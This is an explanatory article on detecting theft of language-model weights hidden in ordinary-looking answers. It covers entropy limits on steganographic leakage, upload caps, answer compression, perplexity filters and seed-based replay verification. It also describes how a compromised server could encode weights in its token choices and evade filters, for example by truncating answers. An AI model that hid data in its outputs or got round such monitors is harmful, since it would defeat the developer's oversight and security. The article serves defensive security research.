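# Checking AI model outputs by recomputation to limit the theft of model weights

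## How weights could leave through a model's answers

Inference verification is a security method in which a separate, trusted machine recomputes a sample of the answers that a company's large language model has sent to customers and compares the results with what was sent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a theft in which an attacker who controls the company's servers hides pieces of the model inside ordinary-looking answers and an accomplice outside collects them. Answers that haven't been tampered with are almost fully repeatable, so recomputing them leaves little room to hide data.

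The target of the theft is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model. Security researchers call it exfiltration when someone moves the weights out of the developer's control without permission. Exfiltration differs from distillation, where an outsider trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one and gets only an approximation of it.

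### Why the answers have to go out

A customer's question, or prompt, first reaches an application programming interface (API) server, which handles traffic between customers and the developer's data centre. The API server passes the prompt to an inference server, which holds the weights and produces the answer.

The inference server builds the answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. At each position, the server runs the text so far through the weights and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. All the random draws derive from a single number, the seed, so a second machine with the same seed can repeat them.

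A developer can block most other connections out of an inference server, such as remote logins, log transfers and file copies, or cap them at a small size, and still run the business. But it has to keep sending answers to customers, because they are the product. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) notes that a developer can monitor and rate-limit this output channel but cannot close it completely. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the data moving in and out of an inference provider's data centres often amounts to hundreds of gigabytes a day. Customers also expect to make very large numbers of requests, which helps a thief go unnoticed. But a thief needs far longer to smuggle out a terabyte of weights than a password.

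### The attack

The attack combines a malicious program on the inference server with an accomplice outside. The program can read the weights, the prompt and the logits, and it controls which token the server returns. The accomplice sends prompts and receives answers through one or more customer accounts. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the inference server completely and that the accomplice can send any prompt. They also assume that data can leave the machine only through the API server. The defence depends on this and other trust assumptions.

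At many positions in an answer, more than one token would read naturally. An honest server picks among them at random, but the malicious program picks according to the next piece of the weights. The accomplice, who knows the convention, decodes the choices into bits. The answer stays fluent and on topic, so a person reading it has no reason to suspect anything.

How much the accomplice can recover depends on what they know about the probabilities behind each token choice. In the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, the accomplice receives the scores of the leading candidate tokens along with the answer. Some APIs return these scores, but when the researchers checked in August 2026, Anthropic's had no field for them, OpenAI did not list the feature for GPT-5.6, and Google had marked it as deprecated for Gemini 3.x. Withholding the scores stops an accomplice who relies on them,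 but a slower leak could still work from the words alone.

Some accomplices would need no help from the API. Rinberg and colleagues describe one who has already stolen a small model from the same service, so the malicious program can send out a larger model's weights through the small model's answers. Another has distilled a close copy of the large model for a narrow set of prompts and uses only those prompts. Because these cases are plausible, Rinberg and colleagues assume the accomplice fully knows the probabilities when they calculate limits, though real attackers would probably do worse.

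### How much a text can hide

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. In the textbook example, the sender alters the least significant bits of a photograph's pixels. The change is too small for anyone to notice, but a recipient who knows the encoding rule can read the message. A model's answer can hide a message in the choice among plausible tokens, and it can hold a longer message when there are more plausible tokens to choose from.

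Entropy measures this openness in bits. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose only four tokens have a real chance of following the words "The weather tomorrow will be". The server turns each logit z into a probability by computing eᶻ and dividing by the sum of these values, which is 16 in this example.

| Token | Logit z | eᶻ | Probability p | −log₂ p | p × (−log₂ p) |
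|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.08 | 8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| cloudy | 1.39 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.500 |
| cold | 0.69 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| wet | 0.69 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 1.75 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If "sunny" had a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, the entropy would drop to about 0.24 bits, even though there would still be four possible tokens.

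A hidden message cannot carry more bits than the entropy of the text that carries it. Rinberg and colleagues derive this limit from Claude Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem, by which no method can compress data, on average, below its entropy. If a text with 100 bits of entropy could reliably deliver a random message of 200 bits, the text would be a compressed version of the message at half its entropy, which the theorem rules out. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) gives the same limit for any scheme whose output is statistically identical to text with no hidden message.

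The relevant entropy is that of the text the attacker sends. An attacker who chooses freely from the whole vocabulary can send roughly 16 bits per token, but this produces gibberish that a simple filter would catch. To make the answers look like the model's own, the attacker has to follow the model's probabilities, which limits the information sent to the entropy of the model's normal output.

Defenders would be unwise to assume that attackers will fall well short of the entropy limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes recent methods that use nearly all the entropy a model offers without distorting its output. Rinberg and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography is sound, a scheme exists that can hide messages nearly as long as the min-entropy (a stricter measure, set by the single likeliest text) in text that no efficient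 test can reliably tell from honest output. The scheme may not be practical.

### Measured entropy

Measurements suggest that current training methods leave less room for variation in a model's answers than the variety of human language would imply. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, which they call the branching factor. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. They sampled from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models at ordinary settings (temperature 1, keeping only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability) and compared base models with aligned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and behave well.

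Alignment cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, which removes 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of answers the drop was sometimes much steeper, from about 12 (3.6 bits per token) to about 1.2 (0.26 bits). The branching factor also tended to shrink as an answer went on.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that model output has lower entropy than human language. It compares millions of words of model output with a corpus of American English and reports entropy rates of about 0.57 to 0.62 per word for the models, against 0.72 for human writing and 1.26 for speech. Because these rates are per word, the comparison is more useful here than the absolute values. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) lists the reduced entropy of modern models' predictions among the reasons why schemes for hiding data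 in text carry so little of it.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama models from 2023 and 2024, and a current frontier model could give higher or lower figures. More importantly, the researchers averaged over standard tasks, whereas the accomplice picks the prompts and would favour those with many acceptable answers. A quarter of a bit per token therefore describes predictable text from a strongly aligned model and is not a safe upper limit.

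### From bits per token to days

To turn these rates into times, we use one reference deployment throughout. It has 1 TB of weights and sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, the same proportions that Rinberg and colleagues use. At an assumed 4 bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day. The assumption is reasonable for English, because a plain English character takes up one byte and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives averages between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token across four models and seven collections of text.

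One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. If each token leaks b bits, a day's traffic leaks 2.5 × 10¹¹ × b bits, and the theft takes

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ (2.5 × 10¹¹ × b) = 32 ÷ b days.

In the extreme case, an attacker would replace the text with the raw bytes of the weights. Four bytes hold 32 bits, so the theft would take one day, while disguising the weights would take longer.

| What the attacker sends | Bits per token | Days to move 1 TB |
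|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes instead of text | 32 | 1 |
| Tokens from the whole vocabulary, as gibberish | about 16 | 2 |
| Natural text, at a base model's opening entropy | 3.6 | 9 |
| Natural text with one bit of entropy per token | 1 | 32 |
| Natural text, at a strongly aligned model's opening entropy | 0.26 | 122 |

Other estimates fall inside this range. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that hidden data can make up about a tenth of the text sent. In the reference deployment that is 3.2 bits per token, enough to send out the weights in ten days. They base the figure on a 2020 result of up to 5 bits per word, which looks generous to the attacker if the model is aligned.

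The rule of 32 ÷ b may underestimate how long a theft would take, because it assumes that the attacker has corrupted every inference server and that the accomplice can read every answer. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker could run at most 200,000 accounts among 100 million daily users, or 0.2%, without being detected. If those accounts drew 0.2% of the text, the theft would take 500 times as long, though a busy account can draw far more than an average one. But the rule may overestimate the time if the thief compresses the weights, because it assumes that the thief moves the full terabyte. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, about sixteenfold and trained it further to restore its performance. It lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. If that held for a large model, every figure in the right-hand column would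 shrink by a factor of 16. They found some evidence that larger models compress even better, but they did not fully evaluate the largest one they compressed.

### Three speeds of theft, and the value of delay

Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by how much time they leave for a response. The fastest end before anyone can intervene, for example when 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment. Intermediate thefts take days or weeks, long enough for an incident-response team to notice and perhaps stop them. Slow thefts take months or years, and the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all the weights.

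In the reference deployment, sending the weights as raw bytes takes a day, close to the fast end of the range. Natural text with between 1 and 3.6 bits of entropy per token puts the theft in the intermediate range. For the theft to take more than a year, the leak would have to stay below 32 ÷ 365, or about 0.09 bits per token, which is a third of even the lowest entropy in the table. The model's natural predictability won't reduce the leak that far, and neither will a cap on total uploads if customers need all that text, so a defense has to narrow the choice of tokens itself. Replaying answers from their seed tries to do this, leaving the attacker to choose between a fast leak that the developer detects and one slow enough to pass the check.

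Slowing a theft also makes the developer more likely to catch the thief by other means. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detection per day, so the chance of completing a theft that takes T days is (1 − p)ᵀ. They count any theft that the developer discovers midway as a failure, because they treat part of a model as far less valuable than the whole. If p is 1%, a thief has a 72% chance of finishing a 32-day theft, a 29% chance of finishing one that takes 122 days, and under a 3% chance of finishing one that takes a full year.

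The paper's own estimates for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 use a much lower p of 0.1%. For 1.8 trillion parameters and text output only, its formula gives 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed weights, with about a 0.2% chance of success. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to 83%, so an attacker who compresses well can undo most of the protection a slow channel provides.

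Brown and colleagues treat p as constant, and acknowledge that this ignores how heavier activity might raise the rate of detection. The simplification matters because a slower leak might also be harder to detect. If a thief who leaks at half the speed is also half as likely to be noticed on any given day, the two effects cancel and the overall chance of success barely changes. Slowing the leak therefore makes detection more likely only to the extent that some risk of discovery does not depend on the leak rate, such as the risk from a routine audit or a server replacement. The other benefit of delay, that the model loses value during the theft, does not depend on detection.

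Neither benefit extends to small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a leak rate of a few hundredths of a bit per token could slow the bulk theft of weights enough to matter but would not stop someone from stealing something short. At 0.01 bits per token, the reference deployment would take 3,200 days to leak 1 TB of weights but less than a hundredth of a second to leak a 256-bit encryption key, which takes 25,600 tokens. Such a key may be enough to obtain the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded storage service and needs only the key to read it.

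## Limiting outgoing data and filtering text

A developer can slow a theft, or make it easier to notice, without recomputing any answers. It can cap how much data leaves the machines holding the weights, and it can inspect outgoing text and block anything that doesn't look like an answer. Both measures stop the crudest thefts, but the developer still has to send customers text, which can carry stolen data.

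### The case for an upload limit

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping uploads. Model weights are so large that a developer might be able to keep total uploads over a model's lifetime below their size and still serve its customers. Under such a cap, even an attacker who controlled every inference server couldn't send the weights out over the network.

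The plan works only if a model sends out little text compared with its size. Greenblatt expected this to be true of a company's best model for two reasons. First, he expected the model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on, because a company planning to run it on far more would do better to spend more on training. Second, under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a common guide to spending a training budget, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Together, these estimates put the number of lifetime tokens within a few orders of magnitude of the number of parameters. Many of those tokens are prompts, which don't have to be sent out. The estimate is less reliable for smaller, cheaper models, which developers train to serve large volumes.

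As a check, Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. The books total 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which take up 3,200 TB at 4 bytes per token, or 32 times the size of the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, his optimistic target for compression, they take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. The argument therefore depends heavily on compressing the answers.

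He gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building. He gave compressing answers and restricting uploads about a 60% chance of being a useful defence, even without a strong guarantee.

A developer can reduce uploads in other ways. It can generate several answers and send out only the best, keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre, and house its own researchers in an adjoining data centre with a separate limit. The cap is simple to enforce. The developer can split the fibre-optic cable to feed several independent meters, and install a cable that physically cannot carry data faster than the permitted rate. But an intruder could still use the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt thought this was a serious problem, though considerably less bad than losing the weights.

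### How the numbers have moved

More recent estimates suggest that a company may send out a whole model's worth of text every day. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guessed that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. With a cap set at normal traffic, a thief would then need one day to send out the whole model. He scaled up from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He counted those tokens as 500 GB, but at his 2 bytes per token they come to 2 TB, which raises the estimate for OpenAI to about 4 TB a day.

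A commenter on the post estimated that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and that a model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed. The commenter based the estimate for the weights partly on Elon Musk's statements that Grok-4 has 3 trillion parameters, or 1.5 to 3 TB, and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion.

These figures are rough, and they cover all of a company's models, while Greenblatt's argument concerned only the best one. But a model that sends out its own size in text every day sends out 180 times its size in six months. To keep six months of uploads below the size of the weights, the developer would have to compress each token from 32 bits to less than 0.18. Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling, because developers had moved towards smaller models that do more computation per answer. He thought the effect was limited, since most of the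 extra computation produces reasoning that users don't need to see.

For now, a cap mainly delays theft. Another commenter asked whether anyone could use the full allowance, since the company would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg replied that the cap is a backstop that limits outgoing data whatever the attacker does. He accepted that a real cap must be higher than average traffic to allow for peaks. A developer can allow short bursts while keeping the daily total fixed.

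Images, sound and video need a much higher cap. Brown and colleagues estimate an average user's text at 240,000 bits a day. One image a day raises this about 50-fold, and half an hour of speech raises it about 1,000-fold. They suggest generating media on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights still send out only text.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place. These limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, and its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expects the limits eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems, but it describes this as a goal and doesn't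 say how low the limits are now. The controls are among more than 100 measures aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. In its accompanying report, Anthropic concedes that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". Building the controls also had the benefit of forcing the company to work out how data leaves its internal systems.

### Compressing the answers

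If answers take up less space, the developer can lower the cap without turning customers away. Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model, generates each answer and compresses it. The outer one decompresses the answer and passes it to the customer. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate.

The weaker model makes strong compression possible through arithmetic coding. It predicts the next token at each position, and sending a token to which it gave probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, which is close to zero when q is close to 1.

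Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. They counted the uncompressed text as about 15 bits per token. Using Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the shared predictor, they compressed the conversations to 18% of that size. They then trained small add-ons to the model for ten topics, such as programming or role-play. The add-on for the right topic reduced the size to 9%, and a program that chose the add-on from the prompt alone reached 10%. Role-play took about 0.8 bits per token and creative writing about 1.7.

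They also asked the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites. On competition mathematics, this gave a compression ratio of 3.9%, or 3.4% when they picked the most compressible of ten rewrites. The customer gets a different and much shorter text, which may suit a mathematics problem better than a request for advice.

The table applies these ratios to the reference deployment. It assumes that the cap exactly matches compressed traffic and that the thief uses all of it.

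| What the cap allows for | Bits per token | Days to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 32 | 1 |
| Text compressed with a general small model | 2.7 | 12 |
| Text compressed with topic add-ons, chosen from the prompt | 1.45 | 22 |
| Short rewrites, compressed | about 0.5 | about 64 |

Rinberg's own conversion gives ten days for the topic add-ons, because he counts an uncompressed token as about 2 bytes instead of 4.

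Lossless compression cannot, on average, shrink text below its entropy, and the same theorem limits the size of a hidden message. A cap on the losslessly compressed size of outgoing text therefore stops a thief from sending gibberish at 16 bits per token, but leaves room for about as many bits as the thief could have hidden in natural text anyway.

Greenblatt's design offers a way to send less than that minimum. In the earlier weather example, the large model's choice among four words had 1.75 bits of entropy. If the small model assigns all four words equal probability, sending the chosen word takes 2 bits. The extra 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the small model's probabilities are from the large one's. If the outer data centre picks the seed, it already has the random part of the choice, and in principle the inner one has to send only the 0.25 bits. Greenblatt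 was not certain which coding scheme would achieve this.

His colleague Fabien Roger tested a simpler case in which the large model always picks its most likely token, so there is no randomness to send. Using a small model trained to imitate the large one reduced the data sent to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write text that the small one can predict.

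Rinberg and colleagues also tried sending just ten bits per answer. A small model, Claude Haiku, generates a draft solution and ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger Claude Opus answers the questions, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner data centre, because it can generate the same questions with its own copy of Haiku. Among problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved, this method solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten bits per answer works out to between 0.01 and 0.06 bits per token of an Opus answer. At that rate, stealing the weights in the reference deployment would take well over a year.

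The control experiment weakens this result because it shows that most of the gain came from checking the draft a second time. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the grade-school mathematics problems, against 23% when Opus answered them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. The answering model also had the correct solution as a reference, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production.

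Arithmetic coding is also fragile in practice because both data centres must compute exactly the same probabilities. A tiny numerical difference between their machines can garble the rest of an answer. Rinberg and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Compressing the stolen weights

A thief can also compress the weights, and can tolerate more damage than a company that needs the compressed model ready to run. Even if compression severely degrades the model's performance, the thief can repair it with further training after the transfer.

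Brown and colleagues report compressing Qwen2-1.5B 16-fold, but their reduction from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the model's developer had used. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 48.4%. Guessing would score about 25%.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. But the researchers used only 50 million tokens to repair it, a twentieth as many as for the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Their strongest evidence that larger models are easier to compress comes from Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold compression. However, small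 errors in the weights don't guarantee that the model still works well.

Fourteenfold compression would cut the 22 days in the table to about a day and a half. The gain is smaller if the company already stores its weights in compressed form, as many do according to Brown and colleagues. Compressing a terabyte of weights from 4 bits per parameter to 1.15 shrinks it only about 3.5-fold, so the theft would take about six days. These figures assume that a frontier model's harder skills survive compression as well as a small model's test scores do, which nobody has shown.

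The same researchers tried to make the thief's work harder. Training a model to resist compression raised the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. They also tested an idea similar to one in Greenblatt's post, which is to keep transforming the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can undo much of this with standard linear algebra. The researchers easily recovered one layer of a model, although relearning the whole model looked much harder. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when, though this helps only after the theft. The mark survived a short period of further training, but they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

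### Filtering by pattern and by perplexity

A cap limits the volume of outgoing data, while a filter examines its content. The simplest filters look for patterns, for example by checking that every outgoing message has the format of an answer. Inference servers do one job, so their traffic is fairly predictable, and Brown and colleagues assume that the developer inspects all of it. Raw weights or an encrypted archive would stand out in this traffic, but data hidden in a fluent paragraph would not.

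Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed a filter that judges the language itself. A small language model reads everything that leaves the inference servers and flags text it finds too surprising. The measure of surprise is perplexity. If the small model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ, then

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + … + log₂ qₙ) ÷ n).

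Suppose the small model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. These correspond to 1, 2, 1 and 4 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Tokens picked uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, at 16 bits each, have a perplexity of 65,000 or more, so the filter catches them immediately.

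Karvonen pointed out that the filter could be quite loose. If 1 GB of unfiltered data went out each day, the 2 TB he assumed for GPT-4's weights would take 2,000 days to steal. The developer could let 100 MB of flagged text through each day, so the filter could wrongly flag many legitimate answers without disrupting the service. Compressing the weights fourteenfold would reduce the 2,000 days to about 140. He also suggested running the filter offline to avoid delaying answers, but an offline filter can only flag text after it has been sent.

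Natural-sounding text passes a perplexity filter because perplexity measures only how likely the words are. If an attacker hides data by choosing words according to the model's probabilities, the resulting text gets the same score as text from an honest server.

The threshold does, however, limit how much an attacker can leak. Suppose the filter passes only texts with a perplexity of at most 8. Each passing text of n tokens then has a probability of at least 1/8ⁿ under the small model. Since the probabilities of all such texts add up to no more than 1, there can be at most 8ⁿ of them, and choosing one conveys at most 3n bits, or 3 bits per token. At that rate, the theft in the reference deployment takes at least 11 days. The developer can't lower the threshold much, because ordinary answers to unusual questions also have to pass.

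In reply to Karvonen's post, Greenblatt objected that a filter is strictly worse than compression. The bits counted in the perplexity score are the ones arithmetic coding would send, so the developer could have compressed any text that passes the filter. Compression would also let the developer enforce a physical limit on the number of bits, and a shared seed could remove the random part of each token choice, which a filter has to allow.

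Karvonen answered that the filter suits a weaker attacker, one who has broken into some of the machines but not the point where the data centre connects to the internet. At that connection, the developer could filter the text first and then compress it. He added that the developer could keep the small model secret and retrain it from time to time. He expected that an attacker without access to it would fit fewer bits into each token, but he had not run the experiment.

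## Replaying an answer with its random seed

A cap or a filter has to allow for the randomness in a model's answers, and an attacker can hide data in it. Replay removes this randomness. The developer records the seed behind each answer, and the trusted machine, called the verifier, uses it to work out which tokens the inference server should have sent.

If two machines doing the same calculation always got exactly the same numbers, the prompt, weights, settings and seed would together allow only one answer, and any other token would be evidence of a fault or tampering. In practice, rounding differs slightly from machine to machine, so even honest servers produce a few mismatches.

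In the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the API server logs every prompt and answer together with the seed, the model release and the code version. The verifier picks logged answers at random. At each position in an answer, it computes the token the seed should have selected, called the prescribed token, and compares it with the token the customer received.

### From the seed to a random draw

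Chance enters an answer only when the server draws a token from the model's probabilities. A short program called the sampler makes this draw.

The operator's settings affect the probabilities, and the most important setting is the temperature, T. The server divides every logit z by T before converting the logits to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the server always sends the token with the highest logit, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Many services also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k filtering keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

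The sampler needs fresh random numbers at every position. Rinberg and colleagues combine the seed with the position's number and pass both through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking output. The verifier can therefore compute the random number for the 200th token without computing the previous 199. This assumes that the attacker cannot influence the seed, since trying different seeds would let them choose among answers.

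### The inverse probability transform

Two sampling methods are common. Ollama and Hugging Face's software, both popular for running open models, use the inverse probability transform. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end, in a fixed order, along a line from 0 to 1. The running total after token t is

Cₜ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ.

The sampler draws one random number u between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in order, and picks the first token at which the running total exceeds u. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the running totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, so the sampler picks the second token when u is 0.60.

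| Token | Probability | Part of the line |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

A draw of 0.62 falls in the second token's part of the line, so the customer should receive the second token. If they received the first token instead, something went wrong, even though that token is the most likely of the four and would read naturally.

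The verifier has to apply the same settings as the server. With top-p filtering at 0.95, the fourth token drops out and the intervals of the other three widen to fill the line. The first token then covers 0 to 0.526, so a draw of 0.51 selects the first token with the filter but the second without it.

### Gumbel-Max

Most modern inference software uses a different method, Gumbel-Max, because it runs more efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. This includes vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The sampler draws a random number uᵢ for every token in the vocabulary and converts it into noise:

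gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).

The server then picks the token with the highest ln pᵢ + gᵢ. It can skip computing the probabilities and compare zᵢ + T × gᵢ instead, which selects the same token.

The method picks each token with probability pᵢ. The token with the highest total is also the one with the lowest value of (−ln uᵢ) ÷ pᵢ. The quantity −ln uᵢ behaves like a random waiting time that averages 1 unit, and dividing it by pᵢ makes the average 1/pᵢ. When several such waits start together, the chance that a given one ends first is proportional to its rate, which here is pᵢ. The method therefore picks a token 30% of the time if its probability is 0.30.

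Here are the same four tokens with one possible set of draws.

| Token | Probability p | ln p | Draw u | Noise g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Second | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −1.23 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.90 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The second token is selected again, and the unlikely fourth token ranks next because its random draw was favorable. In general, though, the two methods pick different tokens from the same seed, so the verifier must run the same sampler as the server.

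Copying the sampler is usually easy. Karvonen and colleagues say its core is a few dozen lines of code, and anyone can read vLLM's. But the copy has to match the original in small details. Rinberg and colleagues point out that Ollama doesn't draw a random number when filtering leaves only one token. If Ollama takes its random numbers from a running sequence and the verifier draws one anyway, the verifier will use the wrong random numbers for later tokens.

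Speculative decoding adds another difficulty. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some versions keep a proposed token only if the large model would have drawn the same one, which leaves the prescribed token unchanged. Others keep any proposed token that is likely enough. More than one token can then be legitimate, which gives an attacker more choice unless the verifier also replays the draft model. Neither team tested this.

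### What exact replay leaves the attacker

If nobody checks the draw, a malicious program can use the choice among the four tokens for its own purposes. Their entropy is

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.65 bits,

which is the most the choice can carry, on average, if the text is to keep the model's natural statistics.

The admissible set at a position is the set of tokens the verifier would accept there. A choice among n admissible tokens conveys at most log₂ n bits. Under exact replay, the set contains only the prescribed token, so the choice conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

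An attacker who knows the seed can compute the prescribed token in advance, but sending any other token would still expose the theft. The malicious program therefore can't add its own message to the answers. The answers still reveal something about the model, as any answers do, and an outsider can use them for distillation.

A seed-blind attacker, who cannot compute the prescribed token, does worse. Suppose this attacker hides data so skilfully that the text follows the model's probabilities exactly. A perplexity filter would pass it. But the attacker's token and the prescribed token are now two independent draws from the same probabilities, and they agree with a chance of only

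0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365.

Replay finds a mismatch at the other 63.5% of such positions, so the chance of finding none in ten such positions is about 1 in 24,000.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar case by running the correct model with the wrong seed, so every answer was text the model could well have written. On two models with 8 billion parameters, replay distinguished this text from honest output with high accuracy after 100 to 500 tokens. A careful thief would deviate at far fewer positions than a server with the wrong seed, so catching one could take much more text.

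The verifier also has to check where the answer ends. A model normally stops by choosing an end token, which the seed determines like any other token. If a server cuts an answer short, the tokens that the customer received all still match, so a verifier that checks only those tokens would miss the truncation. A malicious program that could stop anywhere within 500 tokens could convey up to log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, per answer without sending a wrong token.

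### Scoring the served text in one pass

If the verifier generates an answer again from its seed and compares the two versions, the comparison is useful only up to the first difference. Suppose the customer received "The weather tomorrow will be cold" and the verifier generates "sunny" instead of "cold". The server's answer may go on to recommend a coat, and the verifier's may recommend sunglasses. The developer learns nothing from comparing the later words, because each model run is now continuing a different text. A single changed token, whether an attacker or a rounding error caused it, would make most of the later tokens look wrong.

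Rinberg and colleagues avoid this by having the verifier score the text that the customer actually received:

1. The verifier joins the prompt and the served answer into one sequence.
2. It runs the sequence through the weights once, which produces the logits for the next token at every position.
3. It applies the server's settings and regenerates the random numbers for each position from the seed.
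4. It runs the sampler at each position and compares the prescribed token with the served one.

A server has to generate an answer one token at a time, but the verifier has the whole answer from the start and can process all the tokens together, as a server does with a customer's prompt. Engineers call this prefill, and generation takes several times as much processor time per token.

The verifier checks each token separately, given the text before it. If an attacker replaces one token, the verifier marks it and treats the rest of the answer as a continuation of the altered text, so tokens the server generated honestly after the change still match. The number of mismatches is therefore the number of places where the server departed from the seed. This count matters because, as Rinberg and colleagues note, a token that fails the check could carry about 16 bits, as many as a free choice from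 the whole vocabulary.

The same check finds ordinary software faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. To test whether replay would catch rare faults, they built a sampler that picked at random from the 32 most likely tokens at 1% of positions. On Llama 3.1 8B, replay detected the fault from a modest amount of text. Averaging the scores worked less well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which varies more between honest machines, so they had to combine the scores in ways that give more weight to rare large deviations.

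The faulty sampler also illustrates a slow theft. A thief who chose freely among 32 tokens at 1% of positions would send 5 bits at each of those positions, or an average of 0.05 bits per token. In the reference deployment, sending 1 TB at that rate would take 640 days.

### Fingerprints of the computation

Replay needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Several other methods need less. Most of them were designed for a different purpose, to let customers check that a company is running the model they paid for and not a cheaper one.

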